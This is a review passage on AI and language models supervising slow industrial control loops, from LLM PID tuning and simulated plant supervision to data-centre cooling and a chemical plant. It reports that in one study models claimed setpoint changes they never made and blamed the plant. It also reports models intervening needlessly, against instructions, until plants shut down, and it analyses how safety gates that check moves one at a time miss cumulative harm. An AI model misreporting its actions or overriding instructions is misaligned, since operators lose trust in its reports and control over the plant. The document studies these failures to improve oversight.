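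Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, considers engineers' distrust of adaptive control justified but argues that its failures can be explained and avoided. One explanation applies to any component that retunes a loop from operating data. A model identified while one controller is running is valid only for a limited range of controllers, so a large gain change that looks good in the model may destabilise the plant. Slowness can also be part of a remedy. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, designed an adaptive controller for aircraft whose errors provably stay bounded if the commands it follows vary slowly enough.

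### Language models as tuners

Most industrial loops use PID controllers, which have three gains that act on the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tune these gains. They simulated 200 processes with one or two lags and a delay, and gave each a badly tuned controller. The model received measurements of the response, a diagnosis in words and ten worked examples, and returned three gains. A simulator then checked whether the response settled, overshot by less than 15% and ended within 1% of the setpoint. If the response failed any check, the model could try again, up to eight attempts in total.

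| Model | Acceptable on first attempt | Acceptable within eight |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 77% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 71% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, no extra training | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on worked examples | 86.5% | 95% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with reinforcement learning as well | 94% | 95% |

The small untrained model mostly succeeded by copying gains from the examples, and when it failed it repeated the same answer. The reinforcement learning gave any unstable controller the lowest possible reward, so a fast response could not make up for instability. But about one in 17 of the best tuner's first attempts was still unacceptable, so Shou and colleagues recommend keeping the check in any industrial use. In the four cases shown in detail, a classical tuning formula that used the exact process model had a smaller accumulated error than either large model.

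Their simulations had no measurement noise, actuator limits or errors in the process model, but they cite a water-tank experiment by Wen and colleagues that included a drifting sensor. There, a language model that controlled the tank directly failed to regulate it. One that only adjusted the gains of a PID controller improved the normal response but changed the gains erratically once the measurement drifted. No choice of gains corrects a faulty sensor, so a tuner that doesn't detect the fault can keep retuning a controller that was working properly.

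*Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) compared language models with classical methods. On a single reactor loop, a standard automatic tuning test produced an error score of 0.106, against 0.162 for the language model and 0.102 for the best possible controller. The paper also used a plant with four connected water tanks, where each pump mainly affects the level that the other would normally control. Leaving the pumps at fixed settings scored 22.7 on a combined measure of error and pump movement, where lower is better. Tuning each loop separately by the classical method was worse, at 28.6, and a language model without knowledge of the process scored 29.7. Checking each loop alone would therefore not show whether the two work together.

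The language model reached 12.0 when it had a summary of how the tanks interact and a numerical optimiser refined its answer. An older method that fits the controller to data from one experiment reached 11.1 after the same refinement. Shu and colleagues later found that the language model's consistency came largely from a sample answer in the prompt.

*Large language model assisted interactive design of PID controllers* reports that language models often use relatively high gains to get fast responses, and that the gains vary from run to run. Some designs restrict the tuner for this reason. In *Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor* (2025), language models retune a real motor, but only within a fixed range of gains. *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) tests each proposed change in simulation before applying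 it to the machine.

### Learned shields for adaptive controllers

Another option is to let the gains adapt and check the commands that result. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, do this for robot arms. They start from a classical adaptive controller and add a neural network that makes small corrections to the motor torques. Another network learns a Lyapunov function $V$, whose form guarantees that it is positive everywhere except at rest. Before each torque $\tau$ reaches the motors, a safety filter checks that

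$$\dot V + \alpha V \le 0,$$

where α is the required rate of decay. For a robot arm this condition is linear in the torque, $b\cdot\tau \le c$, so a one-line formula gives the correction.

The formula fails where $b = 0$, because the torque then has no immediate effect on $V$. Cirrincione and Fagiolini show that this happens across a large set of states, not just at the resting point. In those states the arm's own motion has to reduce $V$ fast enough, and they check this by sampling. Errors in the learned model of the arm also weaken the guarantee. An error can slow the decline of $V$ by up to its size times the steepness of $V$, and their bound on the steepness is about 600.

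Tracking error on a two-joint arm fell by 41% with normal friction and by 24% with severe friction, mostly because of the learned certificate. A test on a seven-joint arm revealed a problem with how the certificate is initialised. This kind of shield corrects individual torques, so it has to run at the speed of the fast loop, and a check that ran only when the AI changed the gains could not replace it.

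### Changes that engineers can certify in advance

The easiest change to certify is a change to a single gain within a fixed range. For the tank, the limit $2/T$ is 0.2 per second today. If deposits on the thermometer and the tank wall could double both lags, the limit could fall to 0.1, so the permitted range has to end below 0.1. On some plants, gains between two stable values can be unstable, so engineers there have to check the whole range, not only its ends.

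| What the AI may do | What engineers must establish first | What slowness adds |
|---|---|---|
| Set one gain within a range | Every value is stable, even with the plant at its worst | Time to settle between changes |
| Choose from a list of controllers | Each is stable with the same resting point, and the jump factor is known | Meets the dwell-time condition |
| Turn on prebuilt loops that then stay on | Every combination of loops is stable | Little, because the number of switches is already limited |
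| Propose any gains | Nothing that covers all proposals | Time to test each one against a model |
| Switch to manual | The plant is stable without the loop | Nothing |

Alhazmi's simulated chemical plant uses the one-way arrangement in the third row. This arrangement removes the danger of repeated switching, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of loops, reaching 32 with five. Switching to a backup controller is also a mode change and has to meet the same conditions.

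Engineers can sometimes find one Lyapunov function that decays under every controller on a list. The jump factor is then 1 and the required dwell time is zero, so there is no need to limit how often the AI switches between them.

A fixed range also limits self-tuning controllers. If the adaptive tank could not raise $k$ above 0.09, its drift would stop after about 22 hours. The loop would swing more than at 0.05 but remain stable, even with both lags doubled.

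## What happened when language models set the targets of simulated plants?

Language models kept simulated plants running through some disturbances that would otherwise have shut them down, but they often interfered when they should have done nothing. In one study, three plants shut down after a series of moves that had each passed a safety check. Most of the evidence comes from two simulation studies published in 2026. Rosenthal's study, published in July, let a language model choose the purity targets of a distillation column. Alhazmi's, published in August, had reasoning models supervise a whole chemical plant. Both studies kept ordinary, fixed controllers in the fast loop and gave the models no access to the valves.

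### New targets every five minutes

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it at the bottom and condensing the vapour at the top, where the lighter component collects. Rosenthal simulated a standard research column with 40 stages. The top product should be 99% light component, and the bottom product only 1%. The controllers adjust two flows, the liquid that returns to the top and the vapour that rises from the bottom, and each flow affects both purities. If one controller holds its purity constant, the other flow has only about 1/36 of its usual effect on the other purity. This makes the column hard to control with two independent loops.

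Every five minutes the language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received the purities, the flows, the feed conditions and the error so far, and returned two purity targets with a reason. A fixed program rejected malformed or physically impossible targets and allowed up to two revisions. A run lasted an hour, or twelve decisions. The study compared four arrangements on the same column with the same disturbances:

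- PID controllers with fixed targets
- linear model predictive control (MPC), which plans its next moves with a linear model of the column, also with fixed targets
- the language model choosing targets for the MPC
- the language model choosing targets for the MPC, with a gate that checks each target first.

Comparing the MPC with and without the language model shows what the language model adds, and comparing the language model with and without the gate shows what the gate adds.

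Rosenthal tested the arrangements on a grid of 16 unusual feed conditions. In the target test, the column started with its normal valve settings and had to reach the specified purities. In the disturbance test, it started at those purities and had to hold them when the feed changed. The error score is the deviation from specification, added up over time.

The language model reduced error in the target test but increased it in the disturbance test. In the target test, the 95th-percentile error was 58.6 with the language model and 162.1 with the MPC alone, a 2.8-fold reduction. In the disturbance test, it was 3.90 with the model and 0.38 without it, an increase of about ten times, with a confidence interval extending up to 16 times.

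Rosenthal attributes the good result to the limits of the MPC's linear model, which describes the column well only near one set of conditions. Far from those conditions, the MPC's plan doesn't fit the column, and a supervisor that keeps revising the targets can partly compensate. But about 416 of the language model's 800 runs collapsed, so the score may partly reflect which runs survived. The comparison also left out nonlinear MPC and MPC that adjusts its tuning to the conditions, either of which might have closed the gap. When another language model, Nemotron-3-Super, set the targets, 767 of its 800 runs collapsed.

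The bad result is easier to interpret. The same MPC was running underneath, so a supervisor that left both targets at the specification would have matched the MPC exactly. The whole tenfold loss therefore came from the model's changes to the targets. Nemotron-3-Super also did worse than the MPC in this test, but only by a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

The language model also usually made performance worse at the column's normal operating point. The table gives the error scores there, and the language model's scores are medians of ten runs.

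| Change in the feed | PID alone | MPC alone | Model above MPC | Model above PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more flow | 0.331 | 0.013 | 0.133 | 1.020 |
| 20% less flow | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.198 | 0.549 |
| 10% more light component | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.139 |
| 10% less light component | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.147 |

The model improved on the MPC in only one of the four cases. When it set targets for the PID controllers, every case turned out roughly 2 to 8 times worse than when the targets were left alone.

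### Adopting the drift as the target

Much of the worst damage occurred because, when a disturbance pushed a purity away from its specification, the model sometimes took the new value as its target. The MPC then worked to hold the column at the wrong purity. By the next reading the purity had drifted a little further, and the model used that value as the target too. At one operating point with a high feed rate, this happened in 6 of 10 runs when the feed rose by another 20%. In one of those runs the bottom product, which should contain 1% light component, was heading for 69%. At another operating point, the model kept lowering its target for the top purity as the purity fell in 5 of 10 runs.

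A simplified calculation shows how the drift builds up. Suppose that at each decision the reading $y_n$ is still above the target $s_n$ by a fixed amount $b$, because the controller hasn't finished correcting the disturbance. A model that copies the reading sets

$$s_{n+1} = y_n = s_n + b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_n = s_0 + nb.$$

The target starts at 0.01 and, with $b = 0.006$, reaches 0.082 after twelve decisions. Nothing in the rule pulls it back, so the slow part has no damping in the stability theorem's sense.

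The size of $b$ depends on timescale separation. In the heated tank it would be practically zero after five minutes, so copying the reading would change nothing. The distillation column, however, was still off target when the model read it. In the runs that Rosenthal checked, the purities never returned to within 0.001 of the specification before the hour was over. Five minutes is not necessarily slow for a distillation column, and a longer wait here might have made the mistake less harmful, provided the controller could eventually remove the error.

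Rosenthal traced the mistake to the prompt. It told the model to minimise the error but did not make clear that the error meant the distance from the original specification, so a model could also remove the error by moving the target to the measurement. Adding one clarifying instruction reduced failures from 6 in 10 runs to none at one operating point and from 5 in 10 to none at the other. All ten runs at each point then followed numerically identical paths. The median error at the first point fell from 6.40 to 0.126. Nemotron had shown the same failure in an earlier screening, but Rosenthal didn't test the new prompt on it.

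### What the gate caught and what it missed

A gate that only compared each target with a permitted range would miss targets that the plant can't reach. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a temperature setpoint that is numerically valid but unreachable because the cooling is already saturated. Rosenthal's gate therefore simulates what would happen. It works in four steps:

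1. It copies the current state of the simulated column.
2. It runs the copy forward for 30 minutes with the proposed targets, the usual controllers and the present feed.
3. It tests the result against nine constraints, which cover the two purities, the liquid held at each end of the column, the physical feasibility of the compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators.
4. If any constraint fails, it blocks the proposal, applies the last targets it accepted, and logs the margins for all nine constraints.

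The gate contains no learned component, so anyone with the simulator and the list of constraints can reproduce its decisions.

The gate did not catch the start of the drift, because it simulates each proposal held constant for 30 minutes and doesn't include the more harmful proposals that the model will make later. In the simplified example, the upper limit on the light component in the bottom product is 0.03. The model's first two proposals, 0.016 and 0.022, would let the column reach 0.022 and 0.028, so the gate accepts both. The third, 0.028, would let the column reach 0.034, so the gate blocks it and applies 0.022 instead. The column then stays below the limit, but at more than twice its specification.

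The actual runs followed this pattern. At the operating point where the bottom product drifted, the gate accepted the early proposals and later blocked 23 of 120 decisions, each time because the forecast crossed the limit within its first five minutes. The 95th-percentile error fell from 11.5 without the gate to 0.77 with it, and the median fell from 6.40 to 0.49. At the operating point where the top purity drifted, the 95th-percentile error fell from 9.48 to 0.60. The MPC's own error on this kind of test is roughly 0.38.

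The gate kept the failure within bounds but could not undo it, because the targets it fell back on had already drifted. In an earlier round of tests, 7 of the gate's 48 blocks at the two drifting operating points stopped the model's attempts to return to the specification, because such a large step would have required a negative flow somewhere in the column. This did not happen in the larger round that followed.

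For this mistake, the better prompt worked better than the gate, with a median error of 0.126 against 0.49. But someone had to find the mistake before correcting the prompt, whereas the gate limited the damage without anyone needing to know the cause.

### A specification on the edge of a limit

In the larger round, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and intervened 590 times. Drifting targets caused only a small share of these interventions. In 534 cases, the gate intervened because of an upper limit of 0.99 on the top purity, which was also the column's specification. When the MPC corrected a disturbance, the purity often settled slightly above 0.99, by between 0.00004 and 0.0006. This excess has no practical importance, but it counted as a violation in the forecast.

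At an operating point with a low feed rate, the language model behaved well and proposed the specification itself as its first target. The forecast crossed the limit after 0.1 minutes, before the disturbance began. The gate blocked the proposal and ended the run because it had no earlier target to fall back on. All 50 runs at this operating point ended that way. The gate made operation impossible in a case where the model behaved well, while the cases where it behaved badly continued with some drift.

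Rosenthal sorted the 590 interventions by their effect:

- In 318, the gate replaced a target away from the specification with the specification.
- In 221, it replaced the specification with itself and changed nothing.
- In 51, it ended the run. One of these runs had no disturbance at all, and the model had opened it with an unsafe proposal.

The 318 replacements improved the control. In three of the five test scenarios at the normal operating point, the gate blocked 11 of the 12 decisions in every run and held the column at its specification, so the language model had no influence on the column after its first decision. The error was never higher than without the gate, and after a drop in feed flow it was 0.061 instead of 0.198. Much of the benefit of gating this model at the normal operating point therefore came from removing the model from the loop.

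The obvious remedy is a backoff like the heated tank's. Rosenthal recommends setting the column's targets away from the purity limits by more than the MPC's overshoot, but no run tested this.

### A whole chemical plant

Alhazmi's models supervised the Tennessee Eastman process, in which a reactor, condenser, separator, compressor and stripper form a recycle loop. The product leaves from the stripper, the last vessel. Because unreacted gas returns to the reactor, a disturbance in one vessel can affect the others hours later.

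The study used 13 scenarios, each with three patterns of measurement noise, which gave 39 runs of 48 simulated hours for each supervisor. In 15 runs, the basic controllers could cope alone, and the right decision was not to intervene. In another 15, they could not cope alone, and the reactor pressure reached its shutdown limit. In the remaining nine, the operators changed the product grade by more than the basic controllers could follow.

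Claude Sonnet-5 (at high and low reasoning effort), GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash supervised 156 runs in total. Alhazmi compared them with basic control alone, full conventional control and a scripted supervisor. Full conventional control adds loops that regulate the reactor's feed composition and cut production as the pressure approaches its limit. The scripted supervisor used nine alarm-response rules and had the same information, actions and checks as the language models.

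| Supervisor | Shutdowns in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 runs | Correct final diagnosis in 39 runs | Mean production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (basic control) | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| None (full conventional control) | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Scripted rules | 0 | 4 | 3 | 961 |
| Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 26 | 999 |
| Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 27 | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 15 | 1,001 |
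| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 25 | 1,058 |

Only three of the language models' 156 runs ended in a shutdown, a much better result than under basic control. But full conventional control and the nine rules had no shutdowns in these scenarios, so avoiding one didn't require a language model. The models' most useful action was often to turn on loops that full conventional control runs from the start.

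In one scenario, a change in the feed unbalances the gases in the recycle loop, and under basic control the pressure reaches its limit of 3,000 kPa within about six hours. Sonnet-5 at high effort stabilised the plant by turning on the composition loops, reducing production and adjusting the reactor level. Across the 15 runs with dangerous pressure, it kept the average peak pressure 23 kPa lower than full conventional control did, but the plant took in about 19% less feed.

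The models were better than the rules at finding causes. Their final diagnosis was correct in 93 of 156 runs, compared with 3 of 39 for the rules. But the models often changed their diagnosis during a run. Sonnet-5 at high effort started with the correct diagnosis in only 10 of 39 runs, and reached and kept a correct one in 22.

The models' responses also depended on how the software presented the plant. At first, the summary listed the commanded and measured product grades but not the difference between them. In one scenario, Sonnet-5 took no action while the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off its target grade. After Alhazmi added the difference to the summary, in the same format as the safety margins, the offset fell to 0.2 points with the same model and prompt.

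Counting shutdowns alone can also make a supervisor look better than it is. In a separate set of 192 runs without language models, the plant kept running in 191 under the scripted rules and in 189 under full conventional control. But under the rules, the plant spent about 11 times as many time steps outside its constraints as it did under conventional control. The rules also intervened in 78 of the 135 runs that needed no intervention.

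### Three shutdowns, one move at a time

The four model configurations together intervened in 40 of the 60 runs that called for no action. They had instructions in the prompt to leave self-correcting disturbances alone, and an exact forecast of what would happen over the next six hours if they did nothing. Most of these interventions did little harm, but one ended in a shutdown.

In that run the feed composition varied at random, which the basic controllers can handle. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault while the reactor pressure was still near normal. Between hours 4.0 and 9.6 it turned on the pressure-limiting loops, cut production by 25%, turned on the composition loops and moved two setpoints. The liquid levels downstream began to swing, and at hour 16.5 the stripper drained to its shutdown limit.

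GLM-5.2 also caused a shutdown in a run that combined a grade change with the same random feed. It first identified the feed problem correctly and turned on the composition loops. Half an hour later it changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not occurred. The setpoint changes that followed overfilled the stripper at 22.0 hours.

The remaining shutdown occurred with Sonnet-5 at low effort. The reactor's feed composition was out of balance, but the model misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve and changed four vessel-level setpoints before it turned on the composition loops at 4.6 hours. The stripper overfilled at 11.6 hours. With the same disturbance and noise, Sonnet-5 at high effort diagnosed the imbalance, turned on the composition loops first, and kept the plant running for the full 48 hours. A single pair of runs can't show how much reasoning effort matters in general.

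Every action the software carried out in these three runs had passed its checks. The six-hour simulation compares one move at a time with doing nothing, which leaves several gaps.

The plant can take longer to respond than the forecast covers. In the needless intervention, GLM-5.2 made its last move at 9.6 hours. The plant shut down 6.9 hours later, about an hour after the forecast for that move ended.

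The check was also weaker for liquid levels, because the required margins covered only pressure and temperature. A move could leave the stripper almost empty and still pass, as long as no vessel reached its shutdown limit within six hours.

If a proposed move is forecast to end in a shutdown, the check blocks it only if doing nothing would avoid a shutdown for the next six hours or delay it by more than six minutes. This is reasonable for a plant already in trouble, since every available move may look bad. But if the model's earlier moves caused the trouble, they also lowered the standard its next move has to meet.

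Rosenthal's gate had a related weakness, because it simulated each target as if the model would never change it again. In both studies the check evaluated one move at a time, while the harm depended on several. A longer forecast would help with slow responses, but it still wouldn't include later moves. To rule out such failures, a check would have to show that a safe move will still exist when the forecast ends. Control barrier functions meet that condition, which is much stricter than requiring the plant to survive the next six hours.

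### Removing the checks and adding restraint

Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs of Sonnet-5 at high effort without the six-hour simulation, and again without any checks. The plant kept running in every case. In the original runs, the simulation had blocked none of the model's 468 decisions, and the simpler rules had rejected only three proposals, for slightly exceeding the permitted step size. The checks therefore had no measurable effect on safety for this model and these scenarios. They could still matter for other models. The software rejected 27 proposals from GLM-5.2, but Alhazmi did not repeat that model's runs without the checks.

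A check against needless action would address a more common problem. It would block every move as long as the forecast without action stays within the plant's limits and targets. Alhazmi tested a cautious gate of this kind in a small pilot with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on four scenarios. The gate cut the share of time that the system ran without handing control to a human operator from 100% to 40.8%, so a person had to be in charge for more than half the time. When the simulator did not know about the disturbance, the share was 84.5% without the gate and 39.5% with it.

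### Faults that ordinary controllers can't fix

The nine rules did so well partly because engineers had already built remedies for the Tennessee Eastman scenarios. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) gave language models more to do in *OperAItor*. Their simulated plant combines a reactor with a distillation column, and equipment fails in most of its 20 scenarios. The ordinary controllers can't take steps such as starting a standby pump, and without a supervisor the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

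They tested four small language models with five ways of checking their actions, in 500 runs. The first checked only that commands were valid and within permitted ranges. In the second, the same language model reviewed its own proposal in a separate call. The third used a 30-minute simulation, the fourth used fixed rules about evidence, authority and procedure, and the fifth added a simulation to those rules. The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped.

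| Check | GPT-5 nano, up to every 5 minutes | GPT-5 nano, only on new events | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Every arrangement did better than having no supervisor. No single check was best for every model, and with Mistral 7B the choice made no difference to the number of stops. A second opinion from the same model was the least reliable option, since it increased the number of stops in two of the five columns. Checks mattered most for the weakest model and for GPT-5 nano when it could act every five minutes. With GPT-5 nano and no check, the plant stopped less often when the model acted only on new events, although the software also handled diagnosis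 and feedback differently in those runs. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little.

In one run, a single bad setpoint made the plant stop much sooner. The drum that collects condensed liquid at the top of the column was leaking, and GPT-5 nano, running without a check, lowered the drum's level setpoint. The fast level controller worked as designed and drew off more liquid, which emptied the drum sooner. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, whereas without any supervisor it would have lasted until about 46.

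In another run, a series of moves led to the failure. A hydrogen vent lost most of its capacity, which would have stopped the plant after about 178 minutes. GPT-5 nano kept the plant running by repeatedly reducing the feed and changing the pressure setpoint, and it was still running when the fault ended. But these changes had upset the balance between the reactor and the column, so the same drum ran low and the plant stopped at about 237 minutes. Adding a second call to the model as a reviewer kept the plant running only nine minutes longer. The 30-minute simulation led to a different action that kept it running to the end, so checking individual moves was enough in this case.

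### From simulations to a real plant

These results come from simulations of three plants, and each check predicted the future with the same equations that drove the simulated plant, starting from its exact state. Alhazmi's simulator also included the disturbance that was under way. On a real plant, engineers have to estimate the state from noisy sensors, and their model is never exact. Alhazmi used a perfect simulator on purpose, so that bad predictions could not explain the failures. Checks on a real plant would have the same gaps, plus prediction errors.

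Vyas and Mercangöz also gave the models an advantage by pausing the simulated plant while the models worked. With the simulation as a check, Mistral 7B took an average of nearly seven minutes per decision. A plant that can stop within 20 minutes of a fault would change a good deal in that time. None of the studies compared the models with human operators.

A small amount of evidence comes from real equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change setpoints on a test plant that supplies very dry air to a chamber. A fixed safety layer allowed one setpoint per run and limited its range, the size of each step, the total change and the time between changes. The models had to raise either the chamber's temperature or the dew point of its air into a target band, and they succeeded in 12 of 14 runs.

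The safety layer refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the models were not allowed to change in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The researchers had not told the models which setpoint they could use or what the limits were, so some refusals were to be expected. The limit on total change applies to a whole series of moves, so it is one simple way to address the problem of checking moves separately. However, the chamber's temperature responds so weakly to the supply air that the 3 °C limit on changing the supply air temperature allowed the chamber to warm by only about 0.5 °C. This was just short of the task's target of 0.6 °C, though still inside the band.

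The safety layer's log was also needed to check the models' reports. In at least four of the 14 runs, the models reported setpoint changes they had not made. In one run the model issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, yet in that time it reported five changes and gave readings to confirm four of them. It twice detected that the setpoint had not moved and attributed this to the plant.

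## What has industrial use shown, and does slowness give people time to intervene?

AI in slow loops has run cooling systems for months and part of a chemical plant for years, and it has saved energy. The published evidence measures those savings much better than it measures safety. Slowness gives people time to intervene only when harm develops more slowly than they can notice, understand and correct the problem, and the interval between the AI's commands doesn't determine how fast harm develops.

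### From advice to control in Google's data centres

The best-known AI in a slow loop cools Google's data centres. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the first version, which only gave advice. Google and its AI lab DeepMind trained neural networks on sensor records to predict how efficiently a data centre would use energy. Two more groups of networks predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommending actions that would break operating limits. In a test at a live data centre, cooling used 40% less energy.

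Operators carried out these recommendations by hand, and they told DeepMind that this took too much effort and supervision. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the version that replaced them. It works in a five-minute cycle:

1. An AI in the cloud reads thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of possible actions.
2. It discards actions in which it has low confidence, and actions that break a list of constraints written by the operators.
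3. It sends the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use to the data centre.
4. The local control system checks that action against its own constraints and carries it out.

If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also exit AI control at any time, which returns the system to the ordinary on-site rules. Over nine months, the energy saving grew from 12% to about 30%.

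For containment, the local check matters more than the one in the cloud, because it still works if the AI or its software is wrong. Google also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result. But Google planned to widen that range as the technology matured, and a good record within narrow limits is little evidence of how the system would perform within wider ones. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms but don't report how often the local system refused a command, how often control fell back to the rules, or whether any temperature crossed its limit.

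Later publications have mostly been about the savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% figure in 2018 because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. The same paper cites savings of 14–21% at another working data centre from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions earn the most reward. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) says these figures are not always comparable and may not predict what another operator would save.

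*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, adds a little evidence on safety. It describes a learned controller that first imitated existing control and then had its actions corrected after it chose them. This controller had far fewer temperature violations than one that was only penalised for them during training. The comparison suggests that checking a learned component's output is safer than trusting what it learned, although the imitation may explain part of the difference.

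### Trials in two commercial buildings

Google, DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane gave a much fuller account of a related system in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). They tested it for three months each on the chilled-water plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The AI and Trane's rule-based controller ran on alternate days, which exposed them to similar weather. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were field experiments, not a lasting deployment. It also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that it is.

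The AI chose twelve values every five minutes. Some were setpoints, such as the temperature of the chilled water, but others turned equipment on or off, so the AI controlled operating modes as well. It compared about 100,000 candidate actions each time. All of them already satisfied 59 constraints on the actions themselves, which the software could check exactly. Another 24 constraints applied to the resulting conditions in the plant, such as a maximum water temperature, so the AI had to predict whether an action would meet them. Ten neural networks made each prediction, and the AI stayed further from the limit when their predictions differed more.

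The second filter was therefore a learned component too. Early versions ignored the proposed action and predicted from the plant's state alone. Their average prediction error was still low because the old controller had rarely varied its actions, so the training data contained little evidence of what different actions would do. A filter with this fault can't distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one. Luo and colleagues found the fault with dozens of tests that changed one action at a time and compared the prediction with what cooling engineers expected.

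The AI made a decision every five minutes, which was not slow relative to everything it controlled. A change in water flow could take up to about five minutes to have its full effect. If that is four time constants of the flow loop, the timescale ratio is only about 4, which is Skogestad's minimum. A chiller could not turn on or off more than once every two hours, so a choice about chillers constrained the next 24 decisions. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so the team used fixed rules to make that choice.

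At one of the sites, the trials compared how often each controller satisfied the 24 plant constraints. The AI satisfied them most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller. This is better safety evidence than any from the data centres, but some constraints were so tight that both controllers violated them, and the team then relaxed those constraints. An average rate also doesn't show how serious the worst violation was.

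The building's own control system could alter or refuse an action. If the AI violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action, the building automatically returned to rule-based control. A person then had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. Luo and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

One of the AI's successes also shows a limit of sensor-based checks. The chilled water supply had an upper limit of 45 °F, measured in the shared pipe. A sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the pipe's sensor, so the AI learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to 45 °F. This is efficient if the chiller's sensor is wrong, but if the pipe's sensor is wrong, the water is 2 °F over the limit and every check that relies on that sensor still passes.

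### A chemical plant where AI moves the valves

The longest record comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep its liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Ordinary automatic control had not managed this well. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, describes how an AI from the automation company Yokogawa took over the adjustments. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

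The AI first learned on a simulator. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. In January 2022 it began controlling the valves itself and ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Over the following year, it used about 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems related to the model.

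The AI replaced a slow manual task, but no fixed level controller sits beneath it. It controls the valves directly, which Alhazmi ruled out for a language model. According to Sakura, the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Containment comes from rule-based limits on the AI's actions, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, and the operators' ability to switch back to conventional control.

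How much does a clean record of four years prove? If serious failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

For a four-year record, this is 0.75 failures a year, or one every 16 months. Engineers commonly want a fatal accident to be less likely than once in 10,000 years, so a record this short could not establish safety by itself. The record also reflects the AI, the limits and the interlocks together. Counting how often the limits took effect or the operators intervened would show more about the AI.

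In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several of its control AIs had entered service at a large gas facility run by Aramco, the Saudi oil company. Yokogawa's plant control system has included AI functions as standard since November 2026, according to the company's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The AI runs inside the controller that executes the plant's regulation loops, according to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article written by AI agents. If so, a major supplier is now selling a learned component for the layer that timescale separation is supposed to keep fixed.

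Other companies use AI only to advise operators. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, runs AI models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp that recommend how to separate 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons, and operators decide whether to follow the recommendations. Steam use per tonne fell by about 6% in the first applications, so AI advice can save energy even when people carry it out by hand.

### When the controller has to be fast

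Some systems have no slow loop in which to put a learned controller. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave et al., 2022) describes a neural network that controlled the plasma in a fusion experiment in Lausanne. A tokamak holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields, and a tall, narrow plasma drifts up or down and hits the wall unless something corrects it within milliseconds. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

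At that speed, the network makes 288 decisions in 29 milliseconds, whereas a controller on a five-minute cycle takes a day to make as many. Nobody can review a command or intervene in the 100 microseconds before the next one. The team therefore did its checking beforehand, by training the network in a simulator and penalising it for entering states that could end the experiment or that the simulator modelled poorly. A conventional controller also formed the plasma before handing over to the network. The experiment worked, so AI can be useful in fast control loops, but its safety then depends on preparation and automatic protection.

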